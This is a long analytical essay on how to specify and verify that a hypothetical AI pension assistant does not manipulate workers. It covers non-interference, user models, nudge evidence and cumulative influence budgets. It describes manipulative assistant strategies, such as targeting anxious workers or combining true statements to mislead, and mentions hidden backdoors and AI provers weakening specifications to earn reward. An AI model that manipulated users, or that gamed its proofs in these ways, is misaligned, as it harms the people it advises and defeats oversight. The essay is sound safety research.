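A more general doubt is whether anyone can prove how software will behave. Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic property as one that concerns what a program does. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no algorithm can correctly determine, for every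 program, whether the program has it. "Never invents a deadline" is a non-trivial semantic property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as having at most 100 states.

An example adapted from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows why this is difficult. Suppose an assistant checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and invents a deadline as soon as it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. It never invents a deadline if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. An algorithm that classified every assistant correctly would settle this question and many others like it, including whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which Alan Turing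 proved no algorithm can decide.

Pérez-Acle also proves that some properties are harder to check than others. If the rule is "never do X", anyone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no checkable set of rules can verify every compliant program. If the rule is that the output must not depend on a secret, no method can confirm every violation either, because two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and a program that has stopped producing output looks the same as a slow one.

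These results concern methods that must work for every possible program. A developer needs a proof for only one program and can design that program with the proof in mind. Melo and colleagues recommend starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

A real assistant reads a limited amount of text and does a limited amount of calculation before it replies, so a checker could in principle try every input, but there are too many to try in practice. A message of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms. Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works every time. If programs may run for T steps, any checker that is always right must take roughly T steps on some of them, which is no faster than running them in a sandbox. His simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that such hard cases are rare unless someone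 constructs them. Someone might, since Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

Adding a person to the model need not make the calculation hard. Take a user model with three levels of fear, a true or false belief about the annual charge, and nine positions on the form (eight contribution rates or no enrolment). That makes 54 states. The assistant sends ten messages, each from a list of 20, and P(s′ | s, x) is the probability that message x moves the worker from state s to state s′. A verifier can find the highest probability of leaving her with a false belief by working backwards from the end:

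V₀(s) = 1 if her belief in s is false, and 0 otherwise

Vₜ(s) = max over x of Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, x) Vₜ₋₁(s′)

Here t is the number of messages still to come. V₁₀ at her starting state is an upper limit for every assistant that uses these 20 messages, whatever network chooses among them. The calculation involves 54 × 20 × 10 = 10,800 short sums, which a laptop can finish in moments.

The main obstacle is therefore modelling the worker, rather than undecidability. The verifier needs 54 × 20 = 1,080 probability distributions, each describing how a worker in a certain state of mind reacts to a certain message, and somebody has to determine them. The model must then be validated to establish whether the result holds for real workers.

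### Messages from an approved list

Some useful conditions do not involve those 1,080 distributions. The simplest is that every message must come from an approved list. The network chooses a number, and a few lines of ordinary code display the matching text. An engineer only has to prove that this code can display nothing outside the list, and does not have to analyse the network.

Melo and colleagues describe a more flexible version, in which a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless substitute. If the network always halts, the system's output will always satisfy the judge. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. With a fixed list, human reviewers judge the messages in advance. They will probably consider how workers would take each one, so they still use an informal user model, though the proof does not depend on it.

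An approved list of messages prevents the assistant from inventing deadlines, or from mentioning a worker's dead father unless the reviewers have approved a template for it. The list does not restrict how the assistant chooses among the approved messages, so it can mention the annual charge only when it is low, or save the message about being poor at eighty for the workers it will frighten most. The reviewers have also read only the 20 individual messages, which can form 20¹⁰ (about 10 trillion) sequences of ten, and a sequence can be unacceptable even if they approved every message in it.

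### Messages that do not depend on inferred vulnerability

To stop the assistant from targeting frightened workers, a specifier can require that its messages not depend on what it has inferred about their vulnerability. In computer security, this kind of condition is called non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in 1982 to keep secrets from people without clearance. It requires that what users with clearance do must not affect what other users observe. Here the inferred vulnerability takes the place of the secret, although the aim is to stop the assistant from using it rather than to hide it from the worker.

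Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives the formula for a strict version called observational determinism:

∀π ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two runs, l is the permitted input, o is the output, and G means "at every step". If two runs have the same permitted input, they must produce the same output throughout. The following pair of runs tests two versions of the pension assistant.

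| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted input | Aged 42, earns £30,000, asks how much to pay in | The same |
| Inferred vulnerability | High | Low |
| Output of version 1 | The message about being poor at eighty | The employer's matching payment |
| Output of version 2 | The employer's matching payment | The employer's matching payment |

Version 1 fails, and this pair gives no reason to fail version 2. An auditor who saw only run A could not tell that version 1 fails, because the poverty message is on the approved list and might be what everyone aged 42 receives. The auditor has to replay the conversation with only the vulnerability score changed.

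A proof must cover all pairs of runs. A verifier can run two copies of the system side by side and search for a case where the permitted inputs agree but the outputs differ. Finkbeiner reports that this problem is decidable for finite systems, and that conditions like this one, which refer only to "all runs", are among the easiest to check. But the computation required still grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a large network. It is more practical to keep the vulnerability score out of the component that chooses messages and prove that no data can flow from the score to that component.

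Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even a harmless assistant may answer two identical workers differently. Requiring only the same set of *possible* messages would be too weak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a programmer could legitimately implement it as a program that always outputs the secret. Similarly, an assistant might send the poverty message to 90 percent of anxious workers and 5 percent of calm ones, and both groups would have the same possible messages. The condition should therefore compare probabilities:

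P(x | l, v) = P(x | l, v′) for every message x

where v and v′ are two vulnerability scores. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) develops a logic for quantitative comparisons between runs, together with a statistical way to check them. Such checks give statistical confidence instead of a proof. A few dozen replays would expose a difference between 90 and 5 percent, but a difference between 51 and 50 percent would take tens of thousands.

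An assistant can satisfy this condition and still target vulnerable people through the permitted inputs. If low-paid workers tend to be more anxious about money, it can use pay to choose whom to frighten. The worker's own words are harder to deal with, because the same sentence contains her question and the signs of her fear. A separate program could reduce each message to a topic and some figures, and pass only those to the component that chooses the reply. But someone has to decide which topics to allow, and an allowed topic such as "worried about old age" may still reveal her fear.

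Non-interference also permits an assistant that frightens everyone equally, and it forbids some good uses of the same information, such as explaining things more slowly to a worried person. Security engineers handle similar problems by allowing limited exceptions, called declassification. For example, the specifier could let a high vulnerability score trigger an offer of a human adviser and nothing else.

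### Training without enrolments, and sessions without memory

Non-interference can also apply to training. If the developer promises that enrolments play no part in the training objective, an auditor can treat the enrolment records as the secret and the trained network as the output. The auditor trains the network once with the real records and once with scrambled ones, using the same random numbers both times. If the two networks differ, the records affected training, but a match is not a proof, because other records might still have changed the network. A proof requires showing that the training code, including any later step that selects between versions, has no access to the records.

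Excluding enrolments does not exclude substitutes for them. Workers who have just enrolled may rate the conversation higher, in which case an assistant trained on ratings still gains from getting them to enrol. The operator can also still write "persuade her to enrol" in the assistant's instructions.

An assistant with no memory across sessions meets a similar condition, that what it writes in June must not depend on what the worker told it in March. An engineer can show that every session starts from the same stored state and that the assistant cannot recover what she said by reading the operator's customer records. The assistant then cannot raise her father's death in June unless she mentions it again. But it can still manipulate her within a single session, and she may still feel in June the fear it caused in March, because she remembers that session.

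This condition conflicts with the rule about accepting a first refusal. Without memory, the assistant has no record in June of her refusal in March, so it will ask again whenever she logs in. Storing only the fact that she refused would solve this at little risk.

An assistant could meet all four conditions and still open every session by telling each worker that her children will have to support her, if the reviewers had approved that sentence.

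### Why cheaper proofs do not choose the specification

The four conditions mostly concern ordinary software around the network, such as the lookup code and the session storage. Until recently, proofs about ordinary software were too expensive for most products. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and verifying it took roughly 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

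AI has made this work much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 MB, in a modelled computing environment. The pension assistant's lookup code is far simpler than many of these libraries, so its operator could probably afford a proof.

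The 123 libraries came with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes, and Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned these tests into proofs. The tests already supplied a property to prove, and programmers agree that a crash is a fault. The pension assistant has no such starting point, because no comparable tests exist for manipulation, and philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about most of the cases that such tests would contain.

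In *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue, much as Ammann does, that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. They give an example of how a specification can go wrong unnoticed. Researchers asked an AI tool to formalize the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption was impossible and the false statement became provable.

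A specification for the pension assistant could fail in the same way. "No worker flagged as vulnerable receives a frightening message" is easy to prove for an assistant that never flags anyone. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent has an incentive to weaken a statement if its reward depends on completing the proof. An operator that earns a fee on every enrolment has a similar incentive to weaken the specification it writes.

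It is easier to try out several specifications when proofs take little effort to produce. A specifier could ask an AI system to design an assistant that provably meets the non-interference condition and enrols as many workers as possible. If that assistant frightens everyone equally, she learns that the condition is too weak for her purpose, but only because she already regards frightening everyone as manipulation.

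## Building and validating a model of the user

A pension assistant that frightens every worker equally can satisfy all the conditions on its software, so a specifier who objects to it must add a condition on its effects on workers. Experiments can measure these effects without a theory of how people think, but only for the messages tested, and nobody could test every sequence of the assistant's approved messages. A property therefore needs a validated user model when it concerns an effect on people and must hold for untested messages, sequences or people. The model's required accuracy depends on the length of the conversation and on how far the proved result is below the permitted limit.

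### How errors accumulate

Total variation measures how wrong a prediction is. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the prediction and the truth give to any one event. Suppose a user model's error, measured this way, is at most ε for every state of mind and every message. The conditional guarantee is then

P_true(false belief after n turns) ≤ P_model(false belief after n turns) + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

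*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) supplies the main step. It proves that at least a fraction 1 − ε of the overlap between two distributions (1 minus their total variation) remains after each turn. With ε = 0.01 and 50 turns, the overlap is at least 0.605, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, so the prediction may be wrong by as much as 0.395 in total variation. Adding up the errors would give 0.5.

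The per-turn error ε alone cannot support a better bound. Suppose the model predicts that the assistant never gives workers a false belief about the annual charge. Each message actually has a 1 percent chance of doing so, and workers never correct the belief. The model is wrong by only 0.01 at each turn, but after 50 messages 39.5 percent of workers hold a belief that it ruled out. If workers had a 20 percent chance of correcting a false belief at each turn, the share would level off at about 5 percent. A specifier could include this correction rate in the proof, but would need evidence that people correct false beliefs that often.

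A strict limit requires a very accurate model. If the permitted probability of a false belief is 0.01 and the model predicts 0.005, the remaining 0.005 is the allowance for model error. Over 50 turns, ε can then be no more than about 0.0001. A tester needs about 30,000 observations without a single occurrence to be 95 percent confident that something the model rules out happens less than once in 10,000 messages. The small user model from the previous section has 1,080 combinations of state and message, so validating it to this standard would take about 32 million observations. Pooling similar combinations would reduce the number, provided the tester has grounds for calling them similar.

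The guarantee assumes that the model's error is small for every message the assistant could send, so good average accuracy is not enough. Logs from normal operation cover only the messages it does send. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for retailers. A shop that keeps ordering the same amount and sells out does not learn whether customers would have bought more. The paper proves that if an action was never taken in certain circumstances, no analysis of the collected data can detect a change in the response to it in those circumstances. For example, if a scandal in the newspapers makes workers more anxious about pensions, logs from an assistant that never sends the poverty message will not show that the message has become more frightening.

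The operator would have to send it to someone to find out. Parikh and colleagues prove that any method that can detect a change must cause some loss when the untried action is worse and nothing has changed. They favour a randomized experiment on a sample, for a period fixed in advance, over trying the action on everyone. A shop that ran such an experiment would be left with unsold stock, whereas this operator would frighten some workers.

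### Telling preferences from mistakes

Even a model that predicted every click perfectly would not reveal which clicks were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy π:

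p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. A worker who leaves the default at 8 percent may want 8 percent and choose rationally. She may want 4 percent but never get round to changing the form. Or she may like 8 percent least and have a planner that always picks her least preferred option. Collecting more data on her behavior cannot help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

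The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not necessarily the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She wants whatever she does" takes only a few more lines than a description of her behaviour. Reversing the sign of both her wants and her planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a worker trying to avoid poverty from one who is trying to become poor and fails every time. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible accounts are longer, and call this a conjecture.

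An appendix to their paper uses the same framework to define manipulation. A system *overrides* a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, meaning she does much worse by that reward function than she could have. An assistant that frightens a worker into paying 15 percent overrides her reward function if she really wants to pay 6. But her behaviour is also consistent with her being rational and wanting to pay 15 percent whenever she has just read about poverty, and someone must choose between these accounts before applying the definition. The definition also has no natural baseline, so an adviser who merely fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her reward function.

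The problem affects any condition that mentions mistakes, regret or her own interests. Some specifications avoid it, because an evaluator can use facts about the scheme to check whether her belief about the charge is false, and can count enrolments without knowing what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what counts as approximately rational and which wants are plausible. People constantly make such assumptions when they judge one another, and their judgements often agree. Researchers who study how to infer preferences usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption fails when mistakes are systematic. If inertia keeps workers at 8 percent year after year, it will be mistaken for a preference for 8 percent. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement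 Learning* (2022) describes two remedies, writing known biases into the model of behaviour by hand and learning the model from data. It also analyses which errors in that model leave the inferred preferences intact.

If the planner is known, irrationality can even make preferences easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in some cases rational behaviour reveals nothing about a person's preferences, while a certain kind of irrational behaviour reveals them completely. For example, if the employer's matching payment is generous enough, every rational worker enrols at once, however little she cares about retirement. But if workers put off enrolling for longer the less they care, an observer who knows that this is why they delay can tell from the length of the delay how much each one cares.

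A model of the user could also draw on how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker against Bob. She may want his money and believe her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe his are better. She is after the money if she works out the odds from the cards, but wants Bob to win if she works them out from his confident manner. This approach requires knowing what the steps in someone's reasoning represent, which is hard to determine for a program and harder for a brain.

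A specifier of the pension assistant may do best to rely on assumptions that few people would dispute. If two funds hold the same shares and charge 0.1 and 1 percent a year, a worker who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, provided she prefers more money to less. The specifier can therefore test whether the assistant leads people into more expensive funds. There is no similarly safe assumption for deciding whether she should save 6 or 15 percent of her pay.

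### Centaur and its critics

The most ambitious general model of human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, and held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average score on these people's choices was equivalent to giving the option each person chose a probability of 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for specialized cognitive models. Centaur beat those models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also beat them on a familiar task with a new cover story, and on a gambling task with three options after training only on versions with two options or more than three.

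A verifier working through a long conversation has to feed the user model its own earlier predictions, since no real person is there to correct it. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way on three tasks. On one gambling task, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, close enough to pass the researchers' test of equivalence with a 3-point margin.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task instructions. In the four tasks on which it did best, they replaced the instructions with one to always choose the letter J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's real choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the past choices, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on two. It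 did better with the full text, so it was making some use of the task information. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices, such as how often people repeat their last choice.

This criticism matters for a check on manipulation. A user model could score well by predicting most of a worker's clicks from her earlier clicks, even if its predictions barely depended on what the assistant wrote. It would then predict that a frightening message and a plain one have about the same effect, so an assistant that frightened her would pass the check.

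Other critics object that Centaur does not explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it lacks basic human limits and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Critics' examples reported in Science (2025) include recalling too many digits and reacting faster than any person could. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs cannot show that a system reaches them as people do.

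If a specification only limits enrolments or false beliefs, a model that predicts well for the messages in question is probably enough, even if it doesn't represent how those messages produce their effects. A specification that rules out bypassed reasoning needs a model that includes this mechanism, because the condition is about how a message leads to a choice.

### Predicting belief change in manipulative conversations

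In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what the pension assistant would need. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, including whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. Four language models then predicted each participant's second rating from the first rating and the transcript.

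| Model (without personal profiles) | Correlation with actual change | Typical error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

Predicting the average change for everyone would have produced a typical error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the actual changes. The best model's error was only about 2 points lower. Information about participants' demographics and personalities barely helped. The task was also easier than a verifier's, because the transcripts included the participants' replies, which a verifier has to predict. All four models have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better.

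These figures don't show how close the models come to an ε of 0.01. Total variation compares whole distributions, and a user model could get the distribution right while predicting individuals badly, if people vary for reasons nobody can observe. To measure how close a model comes, researchers would need to ask it for the probability of each possible change and check those probabilities against many people. The small average biases suggest that such models may already be somewhat useful for setting limits on the average effect across many workers, but much less useful for a guarantee to each worker.

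Shen and colleagues also ran existing detectors of manipulative language on the conversations. The detectors' scores correlated only weakly with how far beliefs moved (0.14 at best), which fits what Akbulut and colleagues found when they counted manipulative techniques.

Developers also often use language models to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators varied less than people, cooperated more, and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), 24 simulators differed widely from real users on coding and writing tasks. Such simulators would be poor stand-ins for the worker who refuses twice and gets annoyed, or for the few who react far more strongly than most. Their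 flaws can carry over to an assistant trained with them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) examines how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's later work with people.

### How published effects mislead a model

Someone building a user model could take its numbers from the large body of published research on nudges, which covers pension defaults directly, but journals' preference for striking results over null ones may inflate the effects it reports. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled this research in 2022 and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026). Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for publication bias in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and found no evidence that nudges work. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues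 (2022) also reanalysed the data in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, and their corrected average was −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

Some nudges may have an effect even when the average effect is near zero. Replication Index points out that the average is at best the centre of widely varying effects and cannot predict the effect of any particular nudge.

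Trials that are counted whether or not they were published provide better evidence. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, collected 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most forecasters overestimated the units' results, but nudge practitioners predicted them almost perfectly, so practitioners' forecasts may be a better starting point for a user model than the effects reported in journals.

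A model that exaggerates the effect of messages can make the assistant look more dangerous than it is, or less. Suppose an operator argues that its assistant raises enrolment by 5 points, which is less than an ordinary nudge. This is less than the 8.7 points reported in journals, but more than three times the effect in the nudge units. Published effects can also exaggerate how well safeguards work, such as a reminder to check the annual charge.

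Findings in the pension literature also depend on when researchers stop measuring. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed nine American workplace plans and allowed for people who change jobs, withdraw their savings or opt out later. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by 0.6 percent of income, while earlier research had put the figure at 2.2 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. A user model that ends when the worker submits the form would miss most of these later changes.

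The assumed mechanism may also be wrong. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately. A model in which defaults work only on inattentive people would probably identify the wrong workers to protect.

### Proof against a whole class of user models

A verifier who doubts any single model of the user can try to prove the property for every model in a class. If the class covers every conceivable way of responding, it includes a user whom any message would mislead but who would be fine if left alone. The probability of harming this user equals the probability that the assistant writes anything, so keeping it below 0.01 requires the assistant to stay silent more than 99 percent of the time. If the class also includes every conceivable set of goals, staying silent fails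 too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a system does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function.

Restricting the class of user models makes useful proofs possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fitted to data estimates the chance that one message leaves a worker with a false belief about the charge. The class contains every model in which that chance is within 0.2 percentage points of the estimate and false beliefs persist. The chance that the worker holds a false belief after ten messages must not exceed 5 percent.

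| Design of the assistant | Fitted chance per message | False belief after ten messages, across the class | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the charge | 0.1% | 0 to 3.0% | Passes under every model |
| Shows it on request | 0.4% | 2.0 to 5.8% | Undecided |
| Leaves it out | 5% | 38.9 to 41.4% | Fails under every model |

The proof separates the best design from the worst even though nobody knows the exact model. We would need a narrower class of models, and therefore more data, to settle the middle case. Just measuring a 0.4 percent chance to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 3,800 workers for each message.

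One can also restrict a class of users by how they reason instead of by fitted numbers. Parikh and colleagues cite the classic result that free evidence never lowers the expected payoff of an ideal Bayesian. An assistant that only gives free, honest information therefore passes for every such person, whatever her goals and prior beliefs. The result fails for people with mistaken assumptions about where the evidence comes from. If a worker wrongly believes that the assistant always mentions high charges, she will take its silence as good news and may stop looking. She falls outside the class even though it is enormous, and she may be the typical user.

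It is easier to argue that a wider class contains the real workers, but fewer assistants will pass. Validation has to show that the class is wide enough for the people and messages concerned.

### What a validation report would have to contain

Researchers have checked simulated people in many ways. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists studies that compared average willingness to pay with survey data, correlated ratings, or asked judges whether a person or a machine had written a text. A simulation could pass all of these and still misjudge how a particular message affects an anxious worker. A report that supports a guarantee about the pension assistant would need at least the following:

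- **Scope.** The workers, messages, conversation lengths and dates that the model covers, with anything outside them marked as unverified.
- **Errors for each kind of message.** An upper confidence limit on the error for every combination of message and type of worker, measured on people and messages left out of the fitting. The largest error matters more than the average.
- **A test of sensitivity.** A comparison of how predictions and real responses change when the tester swaps or removes the message, to catch a model that relies on past clicks.
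- **Full-length runs.** Simulated conversations in which the model receives its own predictions, compared with real conversations of the same length.
- **Normative assumptions.** A list of which choices count as mistakes and by whose standard, signed by someone other than the operator.
- **The origin of the numbers.** The trials behind each estimate, including unpublished ones, and how long researchers followed the participants.
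- **Measures of belief.** The questions put to workers, and evidence that the questions did not produce the answers. Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2023 paper that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may incline them to say yes.
- **An error budget.** The probability proved in the model, plus the accumulated error over the longest permitted conversation, set against the limit.
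- **An expiry date.** A plan for detecting changes in how workers respond, including to messages the assistant rarely sends, and the result that would withdraw the guarantee.

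## Extending the check to long use and many small influences

Even if a user model correctly predicts the effect of every message, and the pension assistant keeps each one within the permitted limit, the worker may end up far from where she started. She may use the assistant for decades, so a specifier has to work out what a limit on each message implies for the combined effect of all the messages.

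### One hundred messages that each pass

Suppose the specification forbids any message that moves a worker's confidence in a claim by more than 2 percentage points. The claim is that the operator's fund is the best one for her, and she starts at 50 percent. Separate pieces of evidence add up most simply in log-odds:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability she gives the claim. At 50 percent, L is 0. If every message adds 0.04, her confidence grows as follows.

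| Messages so far | Log-odds | Confidence | Effect of the latest message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 51.0% | 1.0 points |
| 25 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.8 points |
| 50 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.07 points |

The first message has the largest effect, and it uses only half the permitted 2 points. A shorter planning horizon would remove the assistant's reason to build up influence over months, but the same total influence could still arise as a side effect.

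Tightening the limit on each message soon makes it impractical to test. Keeping the total within 10 points over 100 messages would mean allowing at most 0.1 points for each. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 39,000 workers in each of two groups to detect a rise from 50 to 51 percent in the share who agree with a claim, and about 3.9 million in each to detect a rise of 0.1 points. A trial of the whole sequence could detect a rise from 50 to 98 percent with about a dozen workers in each group, but it would have to run for all 100 messages. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) warn in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* against concluding that a system is safe for sustained use because testers found nothing unacceptable in a sample of its replies.

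A large total change isn't necessarily manipulation. If the 100 messages contain 100 independent pieces of evidence, each about 4 percent more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, an ideal Bayesian would also reach 98 percent. If they repeat one piece of evidence 100 times, she would stop at 51 percent. A real worker may go higher, because repetition can make a claim seem more credible. A verifier has to compare the messages with one another to tell the two cases apart.

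### Steps that the person endorses

People can also approve every step towards something they would have refused at the start. In Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to murder. He could give the money to charity, and he would still be a pacifist, so he accepts. He might plan to stop at five pills, but by then he is only 95 percent as reluctant as he was originally, and he doesn't mind dropping to 90. If every version of Gandhi accepts becoming slightly more murderous, he ends up killing everyone in sight.

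Suppose the worker pays 5 percent of her salary into her pension, and the assistant proposes adding one percentage point every quarter. She always accepts a rate one or two points above her current one, and each increase makes her a little keener on saving. After ten quarters she pays 15 percent, which she would have rejected at the start. Each of the ten increases passes Pettigrew's test, which requires approval both before and after a nudge. The whole sequence fails if someone applies the test only to the first and last quarters.

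Alexander proposes setting a limit before the values change. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill. The limit of five pills is arbitrary, but he has to choose it at the start, since the 95 percent Gandhi would rather stop at 90. The worker could set a maximum rate in January that the assistant may not ask her to raise. The drawback is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. By June she may understand compound interest and have good reason to think her January limit too low. One compromise is to let her change it only outside the assistant and after a delay.

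Small steps can do harm even if a worker's values stay the same. Alexander also describes playing a computer game past midnight, ten minutes at a time, because ten minutes' less sleep never makes much difference. If the worker asks every month whether she can put off enrolling until the next, an assistant that answers "one month won't matter much" is fairly accurate each time, but she loses years of contributions. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* also analyses cases where one step makes the next easier. Once she has let the assistant change her payroll deduction, every later increase may take a single click.

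### What formal methods know about composition

A property composes if a system has it whenever all the parts do. For example, "every message shows the annual charge" composes because a conversation is just its messages. Many security properties don't compose. In the late 1980s, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each satisfy a form of non-interference but leak secrets when connected.

A simpler example shows how outputs that are harmless separately can be harmful together. One program publishes a random bit r. Another publishes r if a secret bit is 0, and the opposite of r if the secret is 1. Each output alone looks random, but anyone who sees both can work out the secret. The pension assistant could mislead a worker similarly. In March it tells her that funds on the operator's value list charge less than 0.3 percent. In June it tells her that the fund it recommends is "on our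 list", meaning the general list. Both statements are true, and neither alone gives her a false belief about the charge, but together they could.

In 1994 John McLean showed that security properties of this kind generally still hold when systems run side by side or when one passes its output to the next, but not when output returns as input. A conversation has this kind of feedback, because the worker's reply to one message affects the next message. McLean's results concern information leaks, so they don't prove anything about manipulation, but they give a specifier reason to require a proof that a non-manipulation property composes before relying on it.

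Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, does compose. It protects people whose records appear in a database by adding random noise to published results. An analysis is ε-differentially private if including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e^ε. Seeing the result can therefore shift an observer's log-odds that the person is in the database by at most ε. These limits add up, so k such analyses together are kε-differentially private. The database's custodian can set a total budget, subtract ε for every analysis and refuse requests when the budget runs out. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.04 per analysis, the custodian can approve 25 analyses.

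### Testing an influence budget

A specifier could apply the same accounting to beliefs. Let ΔLₜ be the change in the worker's log-odds caused by message t, and require

Σ |ΔLₜ| ≤ B

With B = 1, the assistant in the first example has to stop after 25 messages, and her confidence can't rise above about 73 percent. Kanwal and Tran's budget for preferences is similar.

This budget penalizes teaching more heavily than manipulation. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her employer matches her contributions, when in fact it does. Showing her the scheme rules might raise her confidence to 99 percent, a change of about 6 in log-odds and six times the whole budget. The budget would forbid showing her the rules but allow 25 slightly misleading messages about the fund. It can also prevent an assistant from correcting a false belief, if creating that belief used up the whole budget.

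Exempting true statements would allow teaching again, but it would also exempt the two messages about lists. A better rule would penalize only changes that move the worker further from what an ideal Bayesian would believe. Teaching and correcting would then carry no penalty, while repeating the same argument would be penalized each time it moved her. This requires a standard for the right belief, which the scheme rules provide for the matching payment, but nothing comparable exists for "I ought to save more".

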